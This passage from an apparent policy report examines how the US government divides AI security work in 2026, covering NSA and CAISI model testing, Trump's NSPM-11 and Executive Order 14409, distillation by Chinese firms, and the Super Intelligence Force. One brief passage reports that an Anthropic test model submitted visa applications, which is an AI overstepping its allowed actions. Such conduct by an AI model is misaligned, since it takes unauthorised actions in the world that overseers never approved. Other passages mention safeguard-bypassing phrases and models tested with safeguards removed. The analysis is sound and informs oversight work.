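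The DeepSeek list also seems to contain a mistake. The agencies wrote that the company copied the models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The error may be only in the dates, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evidence.

Still, the agencies named three more companies (Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI) and judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity. They also covered copying from four American developers at once, which is useful because a firm that spreads its requests across Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok can look like a modest customer to each developer. Anthropic had done some of this without the government, by comparing findings with other companies that had seen the same actors. It had also been giving technical details to the authorities, so the agencies may have learned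 part of what they published from the victims.

The agencies' practical advice is specific enough for a company without clearances to use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night with no idle periods, and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately. Companies can find all of these signs in their own logs, so little of the useful material had to be secret. The agencies also suggest giving suspects subtly altered answers or quietly moving them to a weaker model. That could be unfair to an innocent customer with unusual habits, who would unknowingly be paying for one model and getting another.

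### Knowing how to break in

The NSA says that it brings "a hacker mindset to defense". People whose job is to break into foreign networks know which defences stop them and which only delay them, while a security team that has never faced a foreign intelligence service has to guess. This skill is also why the NSA has a role in testing models' hacking ability, though the agency's interest in keeping some weaknesses open complicates that role.

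*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, gives the fullest account of the threats AI companies face. The report argues that if AI improves quickly, adequate security will require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". It covers 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

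*Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security, from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In the paper's assessment, companies could not reach SL5 on their own. A state can bribe an engineer, tamper with equipment before it's delivered, or use a software flaw nobody else knows about, and it can keep trying for years. Few companies have had to plan for all of these at once, so they would need help from people who have.

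Companies had apparently made some progress by the time of *Security*, a later talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker described SL3 as roughly the level needed to stop advanced criminal gangs and insiders. Companies don't publish their levels, but if the guess is right, there was still a wide gap between what they could stop and what a determined state could do.

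The best argument for involving an intelligence agency is its knowledge of how foreign services attack. It could tell a company which of the 38 kinds of attack those services use, so that the company doesn't spend its money evenly on all of them. Its experts could also try to steal a harmless test file from the place where the model weights are kept. A company can hire private specialists to run the same test, and the 2024 guidance recommends outside testers, but those specialists may not know a foreign service's current methods.

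The NSA's lead in this field is probably shrinking, because models like Mythos now give AI companies considerable hacking ability. The NSA has itself used Mythos, getting around the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), an article on a conservative site that relays a press report. AI models are less help with human risks, such as an employee in debt who has recently befriended someone at a foreign embassy.

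### Clearances and classified computers

An analyst with a clearance can read the original intercept from the Texas example and ask the person who collected it what it means. The government can also use classified computers to run an AI model on secret material, for example to test whether the model would reveal something about a weapon that isn't public. AI companies can hire cleared staff, but they depend on the government for the clearances and the classified information.

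But the FBI and the energy department's weapons laboratories have these things too, and the laboratories know far more about nuclear weapons. The NSA differs in that its cleared staff sit near the people who collect signals intelligence, so its advantage here is again mostly its knowledge of foreign attackers.

Secret networks can also fail in ordinary ways. On 17 November 2026 NSANet, the NSA's internal top-secret network, went down, according to Soha's *Mạng tuyệt mật của Mỹ bất ngờ tê liệt*, a Vietnamese report that relies on CNN. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems hadn't restarted after staff installed fixes for serious security flaws. The flaws were in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the NSA had urged others to fix PHP four weeks earlier. For a while the agency kept most of its employees away from its headquarters, and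 staff who can read certain files only on NSANet can't work on them from home. The agency said that essential work continued, and officials saw no sign of an attack.

### Allied services

The NSA belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If a foreign service tries to recruit researchers in London and San Francisco in the same month, the British and American agencies can compare secret reports and see that the same service is behind both attempts. CISA can also talk to its British counterpart, but it doesn't collect signals intelligence to share.

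Outsiders can see only the public results of this partnership. The agencies have jointly published advice on securing AI since November 2023, and Australia led the work on AI agents that the NSA (2026) joined. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies said in a joint statement that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk", the NSA reported. These documents help security managers in Ottawa and Auckland work from the same advice. But CISA also signs most of them, so they aren't evidence that an intelligence agency has to be involved. The secret reports would be better evidence, though they won't be published.

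### What an intelligence agency lacks

The defence department has claimed since the centre's founding that the NSA's "unique talent and expertise" suit it to this work, according to the US military's Joint Base San Antonio. The centre's page refers to decades of expertise in AI. Such expertise is plausible in code-breaking and sorting through intercepted messages, but private companies build the most capable models and employ most of the people who understand how those models behave.

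Government salary limits make it harder for the NSA to hire experienced AI researchers, because AI companies can offer them several times as much, often with shares on top. Some people will always choose the NSA for its interesting problems and sense of service. The agency also wants to win back specialists who have left in recent years, according to *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital* (Grumaz, 2026), which a retired Romanian general wrote from press reports. A shortage of people would matter less if the agency only had to understand attackers, but it also has to judge what new models can do, which requires people who know how to get the best out of them.

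The agency is also reorganising. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, plans five new organisations, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, and wants them fully working by mid-January 2027. Grumaz writes that it's unclear whether they will replace the existing directorates or sit on top of them. The last overhaul of this size, in 2016, merged the agency's offensive and defensive work. According to RedState, the NSA never finished that overhaul, and it frustrated the staff. The new one could move people at the security centre to other jobs soon after AI companies have got to know them.

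Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the NSA is good at this. The agency probably can't say when it has stopped a foreign service from stealing an AI model, and it has little reason to announce a theft it missed. Anthropic's reports have their own bias, since catching spies makes a company look competent. But other companies can compare the reports with their own records, and customers can leave if they lose confidence.

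The NSA also knows much less about harms that don't involve computer networks. A model might help someone make a dangerous virus, or persuade thousands of pensioners to hand over their savings. Intercepted messages might reveal that a foreign group is planning either of these things, but a biologist with a laboratory would have to test whether the model's instructions for growing the virus work. Nearly everything the centre has published is about protecting systems, data and software. In October 2026 it contributed to guidance on preparing for incidents while companies train and test AI, but it did so with NIST, the civilian standards institute, whose staff have more experience testing models.

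## Who does what in the United States?

Until June 2026, an AI company that wanted the American government to test a new model was supposed to start with a civilian institute at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. President Joe Biden set up that arrangement in October 2024 through National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on AI and national security. It made the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact for companies willing to let officials test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025.

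Biden gave some of the testing to other agencies because it involved secrets. He told the NSA to develop classified tests of how much a model could help with hacking, and the nuclear weapons branch of the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. The institute would lead the unclassified tests, which also covered hacking, along with biological and chemical weapons. Intelligence officials had a larger role in protecting AI developers from foreign states. Biden asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to work with Commerce and several other departments and identify the parts of the AI supply chain that a foreign government could most plausibly disrupt.

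Companies did not have to take part in the testing, but they knew whom to contact first. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies NSM-25 as applying mainly to the government, and Nguyen describes the testing as voluntary.

### What Trump changed

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), issued the same day, called NSM-25 "outdated" and complained that it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single suppliers. None of these complaints clearly concerned who should test models or protect AI companies.

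The division of work changed anyway. In Nguyen's reading, the national security agencies now do their own testing, and a company selling to them accepts the checks as a term of its contract. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official whose assessment appears alongside Nguyen's, saw more continuity than change. The two views are compatible, because he was mostly thinking about how soldiers and commanders use AI, where both presidents wanted a human to be accountable. Civil liberties groups were more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

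Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, and the text never mentions the Commerce Department. Horizon reports that this surprised some people, because CAISI already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers. The repeal removed the president's instruction that companies should go to CAISI first, but it didn't close CAISI or cancel those agreements. According to press reports that Horizon cites, the NSA kept working with CAISI on evaluations.

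### Four security tasks in NSPM-11

The task that matters most to AI companies is developing security partnerships with them. Trump gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director 120 days to do this with "willing" firms. If a company were building a data centre to train its next model, the agencies might tell it which foreign services are interested in the site, stage a mock theft, help it vet the people who will look after the servers, and pay for security research that no single company would do alone. They could also give it technical help like that already given to military suppliers.

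The company can decline all of this, but it may face similar demands later if it wants government work. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's general principles will probably become contract requirements.

Trump's quarrel with Anthropic complicates the partnerships. A company that loses its contracts for repeatedly acting against his policy may still have a model that foreign spies want. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including to share threat intelligence. So the defence department could drop a supplier while the NSA kept warning it about spies, as long as the head of the agency reported the exception in writing to the White House within 30 days. It isn't clear that a simple warning would need an exception.

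The second task is a joint strategy for managing AI risks, led by the director of national intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director. The NSA director's role is that of "National Manager", the official responsible for the security of classified and military networks. The three have to set basic AI security practices for the "national security enterprise", which Trump defined as the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. He gave the purpose as protecting "America's most critical AI systems", but his definition doesn't include the large AI companies, whose newest models many people would put at the top of a list of such systems.

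The NSA and the director of national intelligence also have to write standard methods for testing AI that the government uses. Without shared methods, the Navy and the CIA might buy the same model, test it in different ways and reach different conclusions about whether it's reliable. These methods are separate from the classified hacking test in the June order.

Finally, Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI. That covers foreign chips and models, how other countries use them, and their AI policies. An analyst might study how good a new Chinese model is, or whether Beijing plans to make its AI companies share their models with the army. The Secretary of State has to work out how to share the findings with allies. The intelligence assignment is the clearest in NSPM-11, since one official leads it and nobody else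 has an obvious claim to it. But it depends on cooperation between the CIA and the director's office, which had largely stopped by then.

### Defending networks and fixing software

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals more with defending against AI than with protecting it. Section 2 divided the work by type of network. It required the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of agencies that sets the rules for national security systems, to give priority to defending those systems. The Secretary of War had to do the same for his department's systems, and CISA for civilian ones.

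CISA issues binding directives to civilian agencies, but its role extends beyond the government's own computers. It also has to expand programmes that provide AI defence tools and help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain them. Where appropriate, that includes access to "covered frontier models", which the NSA director has judged to be especially capable at hacking. CISA had 30 days to do this, although the NSA, the Treasury and CISA had 60 days to create the process for deciding which models were covered.

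The most unusual task is the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check its software and finds a flaw in a program that also controls valves at water plants. As Trump described it, the clearinghouse would work roughly like this:

1. It would check who else was already scanning the program.
2. Its specialists would confirm that the flaw was real. AI models can produce a lot of convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.
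3. It would decide how urgent the repair was compared with everything else on its list, and press the program's maker to write one.
4. It would help get the repair to the water plants, many of which may not have anyone whose job is to install it.

All of this is voluntary for companies, so the Treasury can't use the order to make a software firm write a fix or a water plant install it. CISA already does similar work, helping researchers report flaws to software makers and keeping a public list of flaws that attackers are using.

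Trump didn't explain why the Treasury should lead. Bessent's alarm about Mythos is the most likely reason, and banks probably have more money and staff for finding flaws than water companies do. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury office would do the work or how many people it had. The department's AI office, created in 2025, mostly deals with the Treasury's own use of AI. Another office does work closer to the job, sharing threat information with banks and coordinating their response to attacks, but its experience is in finance. The NSA and CISA both have far more experience with software flaws, but they only advise.

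### Tasks and deadlines

The table lists the main security tasks in the two documents. The deadlines count from the day Trump signed each one.

| Task | Lead | Consulted or coordinating | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | | | |
| Defend national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | None named | 2 July |
| Defend the defence department's systems | Secretary of War | None named | 2 July |
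| Issue directives to civilian agencies and widen access to AI defence tools | CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, national cyber director | 2 July |
| Set up the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI that finds flaws | White House budget office | National cyber director, CISA | 2 July |
| Expand hiring of cyber specialists | Office of Personnel Management | None named | 1 August |
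| Create the classified hacking test and the voluntary framework for companies | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, science adviser, NIST | 1 August |
| **NSPM-11** | | | |
| Set rules for using AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office | Science adviser, intelligence agencies | 3 September |
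| Plan secure computing facilities and a place to test AI | Science adviser, White House budget office | War, Energy, director of national intelligence, NSA | 3 September |
| Develop security partnerships with companies | War, Energy, director of national intelligence, NSA | Science adviser | 3 October |
| Write the joint risk strategy | Director of national intelligence, War, NSA | Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury | 3 October |
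| Submit standard testing methods | War through the NSA, director of national intelligence | Science adviser and national cyber director, as reviewers | 3 October |
| Collect and analyse intelligence on foreign AI | Director of national intelligence | Intelligence agencies; State for work with allies | None |

Outsiders can check only some of these deadlines. CISA normally publishes its binding directives, and software makers need to know about the clearinghouse for it to be of much use. But officials could meet the 3 October deadlines for the risk strategy and the testing methods without publishing anything, because Trump required them only to send drafts to the White House for review. The annex to NSPM-11 that he ordered by 3 September is classified.

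The clearest public sign of progress on the partnerships is the September advisory about Chinese companies copying American models through distillation. Trump had named distillation as something the partnerships should help with, and the advisory came out 25 days before the deadline. But anyone could download it, so it doesn't prove that the NSA had reached an agreement with any particular company.

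### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, the day after the last of those deadlines, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management. The group answers to Trump and Wiles and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

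Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent would also be members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and lists David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

Trump didn't say what powers the task force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. In practice it has to use the powers of its members. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies that deceive consumers, Michael's department can offer or withhold contracts, and Kupor can make it easier to hire engineers. But none of the four leaders runs a body whose main job is to defend civilian networks or test new models, and Cairncross, whose job was already to coordinate cyber policy, is not among them.

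The White House released little detail about the task force, so much of what is known about its charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times, the charter covers AI risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, as well as biological threats and the water supply. It gives the group 120 days to send Trump a report, which must also address civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The group is also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

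Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The leaders had warned AI companies that week that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account.

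They did assign some work. Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents, and Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord, the voluntary agreement that AI executives signed in late September. The group also agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". If the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology writes it, as seems likely, Sacks will be involved twice, because he co-chairs the council. The investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, are also members. Both know the industry well and have large financial interests in it.

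By early December, the companies had met with government officials and promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz. They also want an independent committee, which will judge whether they are keeping to the accord, to meet by 31 January 2027. If it meets that day, the Super Intelligence Force will have less than two weeks to take account of its work before the report is due.

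Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through discussion, and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, handle risk. But both regulators have legal powers over the firms they supervise, and bankers know this when they talk to them. Two House Democrats made related complaints. Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would amount to more than public relations. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy has also drawn objections about secrecy and oversight.

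### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Its main purpose is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to the National Law Review. The task force also recommends enforcement priorities, writes guidance for prosecutors and advises on legislation. Two senior officials chair it on behalf of the Attorney General, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

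Prosecutors might want such a group in a case like the theft of a model's weights. If the contractor worked in California and copied the weights to a rented server in Virginia, federal prosecutors in both places could open cases. One office might want to arrest him quickly while the other was still using him to find his foreign contacts. The new task force can "deconflict" such cases inside the department, and is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It has no authority over the NSA or CISA, so it can't settle whether to warn the power companies before the arrest.

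The task force could also slow cases down. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. The memorandum doesn't appear to require its approval, but notification tends to delay investigations, according to an article in the National Law Review. It also gives defence lawyers another office to lobby. A delay of a few days could matter a lot if a foreign intelligence service is still copying files, though it may not in a long fraud case.

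The task force has absorbed an AI group that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court. Some staff may therefore be challenging a state's AI laws while asking that state's police for help with a stolen model.

The reorganisation is smaller than the new names can make it look. On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address, after Trump ordered the change of wording across the executive branch. The office's existing programmes and contracts carried on as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

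### Too many leads

An AI company with a capable new model could now hear from many officials. The NSA and the energy department might offer a partnership, and the Treasury might ask about software flaws the model has found. CISA has a programme for working with AI companies on cyber defence, and CAISI has its testing agreements. Since October, Michael has wanted incident reports, and Clayton and Cairncross have wanted to know about progress on the accord. In the White House memorandum, Trump told agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies, but only "when practicable".

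Several of the tasks also have more than one lead. Four officials share responsibility for the partnerships, three for the risk strategy and three for the classified hacking test. Shared leadership can help when each agency has something the others need, which is mostly true here. The energy department, for example, knows about nuclear weapons, and the NSA knows about hackers. But if a company asks for help in October and is still waiting in January, each of the four officials who share the partnerships could reasonably think another was handling the request. Naming one of them as the first contact would take little effort.

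Departments have traditionally settled such disputes through the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Horizon says that Trump gave the council no role in the order, which is nearly right, although CISA has to consult the national security adviser about its directives. Under NSPM-11, the adviser reviews the joint risk strategy and receives reports of contract exceptions. The adviser, Marco Rubio, is also Secretary of State and presumably has little time for this work. Press accounts suggest that the council's cyber staff weren't central to drafting the order.

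That left Cairncross and Wiles to settle disputes, and Cairncross's small office lost some of its AI staff around the time of the order. The Super Intelligence Force could take over that work, and its chair, Clayton, has the president's backing for now. But he isn't neutral, because he also leads one of the agencies that will be arguing. If the intelligence agencies want to keep a threat quiet and CISA wants to publish it, his own agency will be on one side of the dispute.

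### CISA's capacity

CISA has a part in four of the seven tasks in the order, more than any other operational agency, but it is poorly equipped to do them. It has lost about a third of its staff and was on its third acting director by June, according to Horizon. It is also responsible for coordinating security advice across 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

The losses probably matter more for hands-on help than for writing directives. A few experienced people can write a directive that applies to every civilian agency at once. Helping a rural hospital choose an AI tool, install it and understand its warnings takes hours, and the next hospital needs the same help. The small organisations that Trump singled out need the most help of this kind. AI tools might eventually do some of the work, but hospitals first need people to set the tools up.

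Trump responded by ordering more hiring of cyber specialists through Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in government for limited periods. That could fill some gaps, although many recruits will leave just as they have learned how their agency works. The order doesn't reserve any of them for CISA, and all of its provisions depend on funding from Congress.

### Commerce's export controls

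Within weeks of Trump's order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon. Commerce had usually applied these controls to chips and chipmaking machines. Trump had mostly left the department out, and neither the order nor NSPM-11 mentions export controls or the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs them.

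This fits poorly with the order's voluntary approach. Trump wrote that nothing in its section on testing authorised compulsory licensing for the release of new models. But that sentence only limits what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves their existing legal powers. So a developer could give the NSA early access to a model and agree with the government on which partners should get it first, and Commerce could still cut off its customers in Berlin. Commerce can stop a sale, while the other agencies on the list mostly offer AI companies help or ask them for information.

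The government has good reason to have that power, since a voluntary framework can't restrain a company that refuses to take part. But the people who use the power aren't clearly connected to the people who do the testing. Commerce advises on the classified hacking test through NIST, not the export bureau. Officials could easily pass the results across the department, but neither document requires them to, so the government could restrict a model without asking the agencies that know most about what it can do.

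Neither document mentions the health department, which would have to respond if a model helped someone make a virus. The Super Intelligence Force has since added biological threats to its list, but its four leaders run an intelligence office, a consumer protection agency, a military research department and the government's personnel service.

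## Who should test the most capable models, an intelligence agency or a civilian one?

When Trump put the NSA in charge of judging AI models in June 2026, the government already had a civilian office, CAISI, that tested models before release under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to suit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

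If a tester asks the planned commercial version of a model how to break into a hospital's network, it will probably refuse. That refusal shows that the safeguards worked once, but not what the model could do for a thief who had copied the weights and removed the safeguards, or for a customer who had found a phrase that gets around them. Developers therefore often give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers can measure the underlying ability.

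Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing. CAISI runs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who give it regular feedback. The NSA was a founding member in 2024. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. So before the June order, an NSA hacking specialist could already have helped test an unreleased model in a secure room, under an agreement that a civilian agency had negotiated. NIST didn't say how many of the 40 evaluations were done this way.

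CAISI's weak point is its legal basis. NIST said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had directed CAISI to serve as the industry's main contact, and it cited no act of Congress. A later secretary could presumably give the job to someone else, and a company could stop sending models.

CAISI is also small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A director hired in April 2026 lasted only days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs CAISI too. The administration has also renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

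### The pause in publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's account of the Journal story, names Cairncross as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, but did not address the reported pause.

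Later events support the report. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre's assessments had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that it still wasn't publishing its research. Officials had presented the pause as temporary, but it outlasted the order's 60-day deadline by at least three months. The pause doesn't seem to cover everything the centre writes, since its staff worked with the NSA and CISA on the October guidance about incidents during AI training and testing. That guidance doesn't rate any company's model, though.

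In September 2025 CAISI reported security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. An Ohio insurance company that wants to run a free Chinese model on its own computers probably can't test it for hidden weaknesses, but it can read a government report. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and, as far as possible, keep publishing. He also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise".

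### What Section 3 of the order does

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability. In consultation with NIST and others, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the classified test and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The NSA director makes the final decision on which models pass the threshold. He has to consult Cairncross, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in his own department, but not the Commerce Department. So NIST advises on how to build the test, but the director doesn't have to ask the government's civilian testers what they found.

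The wording also leaves some doubt about how much the NSA director decides. Trump assigned three agencies to set the threshold, then wrote that the director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or only deciding whether a particular model passes it. The second reading seems more natural, because there would be no need to involve three agencies if the director could set the threshold alone.

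In May the Washington Post reported that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). An early draft of the executive order gave the commerce secretary a part in building the test, and the final version required him to act through the director of NIST, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal.

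Suppose an American company is finishing a model in early 2027 and wants to take part in the process.

- **1 March:** The company tells the government that its model may qualify, and officials run the classified test.
- **20 March:** The NSA director decides that it's a covered frontier model.
- **1 April:** The company gives the government access, on agreed terms about confidentiality, security and intellectual property. This can last up to 30 days, so it ends by 1 May. Meanwhile the company and the government choose "trusted partners", perhaps a bank, a power company and the maker of a web browser.
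- **1 May:** The partners get the model and use it to find and repair flaws in their own software.
- **1 July:** The company sells the model to the public.

Trump counted the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", so the government sees the model before they do. Many reports get this wrong. For example, Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the period comes before public release. If that were right, the government in this example would get the model on 1 June, a month after the bank. Trump didn't limit how long the initial test could take or how long the partners could have the model to themselves, so the whole process could last much longer than 30 days.

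A company can decline to take part, and Trump ruled out using Section 3 to create a compulsory licence. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a company can't opt out of the label, and complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the company's help, so his point applies mostly to models already on sale, which the agency can use like any other customer. The order attaches no penalty to the label, although a company might still worry about how customers would react to it.

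### From June to December

The government intervened in model releases before it finished the framework. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, then restored access after weeks of negotiation. It also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with officials, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to a cyber model.

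A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, telling CNBC in July that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report on the interview. That was legally true under Section 3. But Anthropic had just learned that the government could use other powers to stop its sales, so its competitors had good reason to volunteer.

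The White House says it completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

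The public can't read the framework. The order makes the hacking test and the threshold secret but not the framework itself, yet Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials still had no plans to publish it. It was also unclear who could be a trusted partner, including whether any foreign government could be one. Most of what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the company keeps to itself) that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Several officials would run the review together and keep the models in high-security environments that log access in detail.

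Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible. This lets the government test roughly what customers will get. But if it finds a serious problem two weeks before a launch, the company will be under a lot of pressure to go ahead anyway. Testing an earlier version would leave more time to fix the problem.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The White House told developers this on the same day that Cairncross told a security conference he wanted the whole world to adopt American open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Leaving them out makes little sense for security. A company can withdraw a closed model if testers missed something, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so early testing matters more for open models. The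 framework also leaves out the best Chinese open models. CAISI was testing some of them and publishing the results until officials told it to stop.

Critics with quite different politics disliked the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

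On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". The order doesn't give it that right. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean, for example, using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which companies were involved, and his remarks don't show that any had handed over a model under the new programme.

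His remarks were about using models as well as judging them. The NSA is a customer, and parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute in June. An agency that wants the best tools for its own work may be reluctant to delay a model or share it with others.

The strongest claim about the NSA's influence came in December, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He didn't name the models, mentioning only the companies' work on encryption, or say who told him. The claim contradicts what the White House said in July, but it fits what the government did openly to Anthropic in June. If it's accurate, the NSA has become close to a regulator without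 the legal powers of one, and companies can't easily appeal its decisions because nobody admits making them.

### The case for the NSA

Deciding how much hacking ability is too much takes knowledge of real attacks. Suppose a model finds a way into a common office router in three hours. A university laboratory can record the time, but the NSA may also know that a foreign spy service gave up on the same router after two months, which would make the result much more alarming. Or it may know that criminals have been breaking into that router for years, in which case the model adds little to the threat.

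The test's contents may also need protecting. A realistic hacking test might include software flaws that haven't been fixed yet, or a copy of the network that runs an air defence system. Publishing the test would give attackers the flaws and show foreign governments what worries American planners. The NSA already has the staff with security clearances and the classified computers to run such a test.

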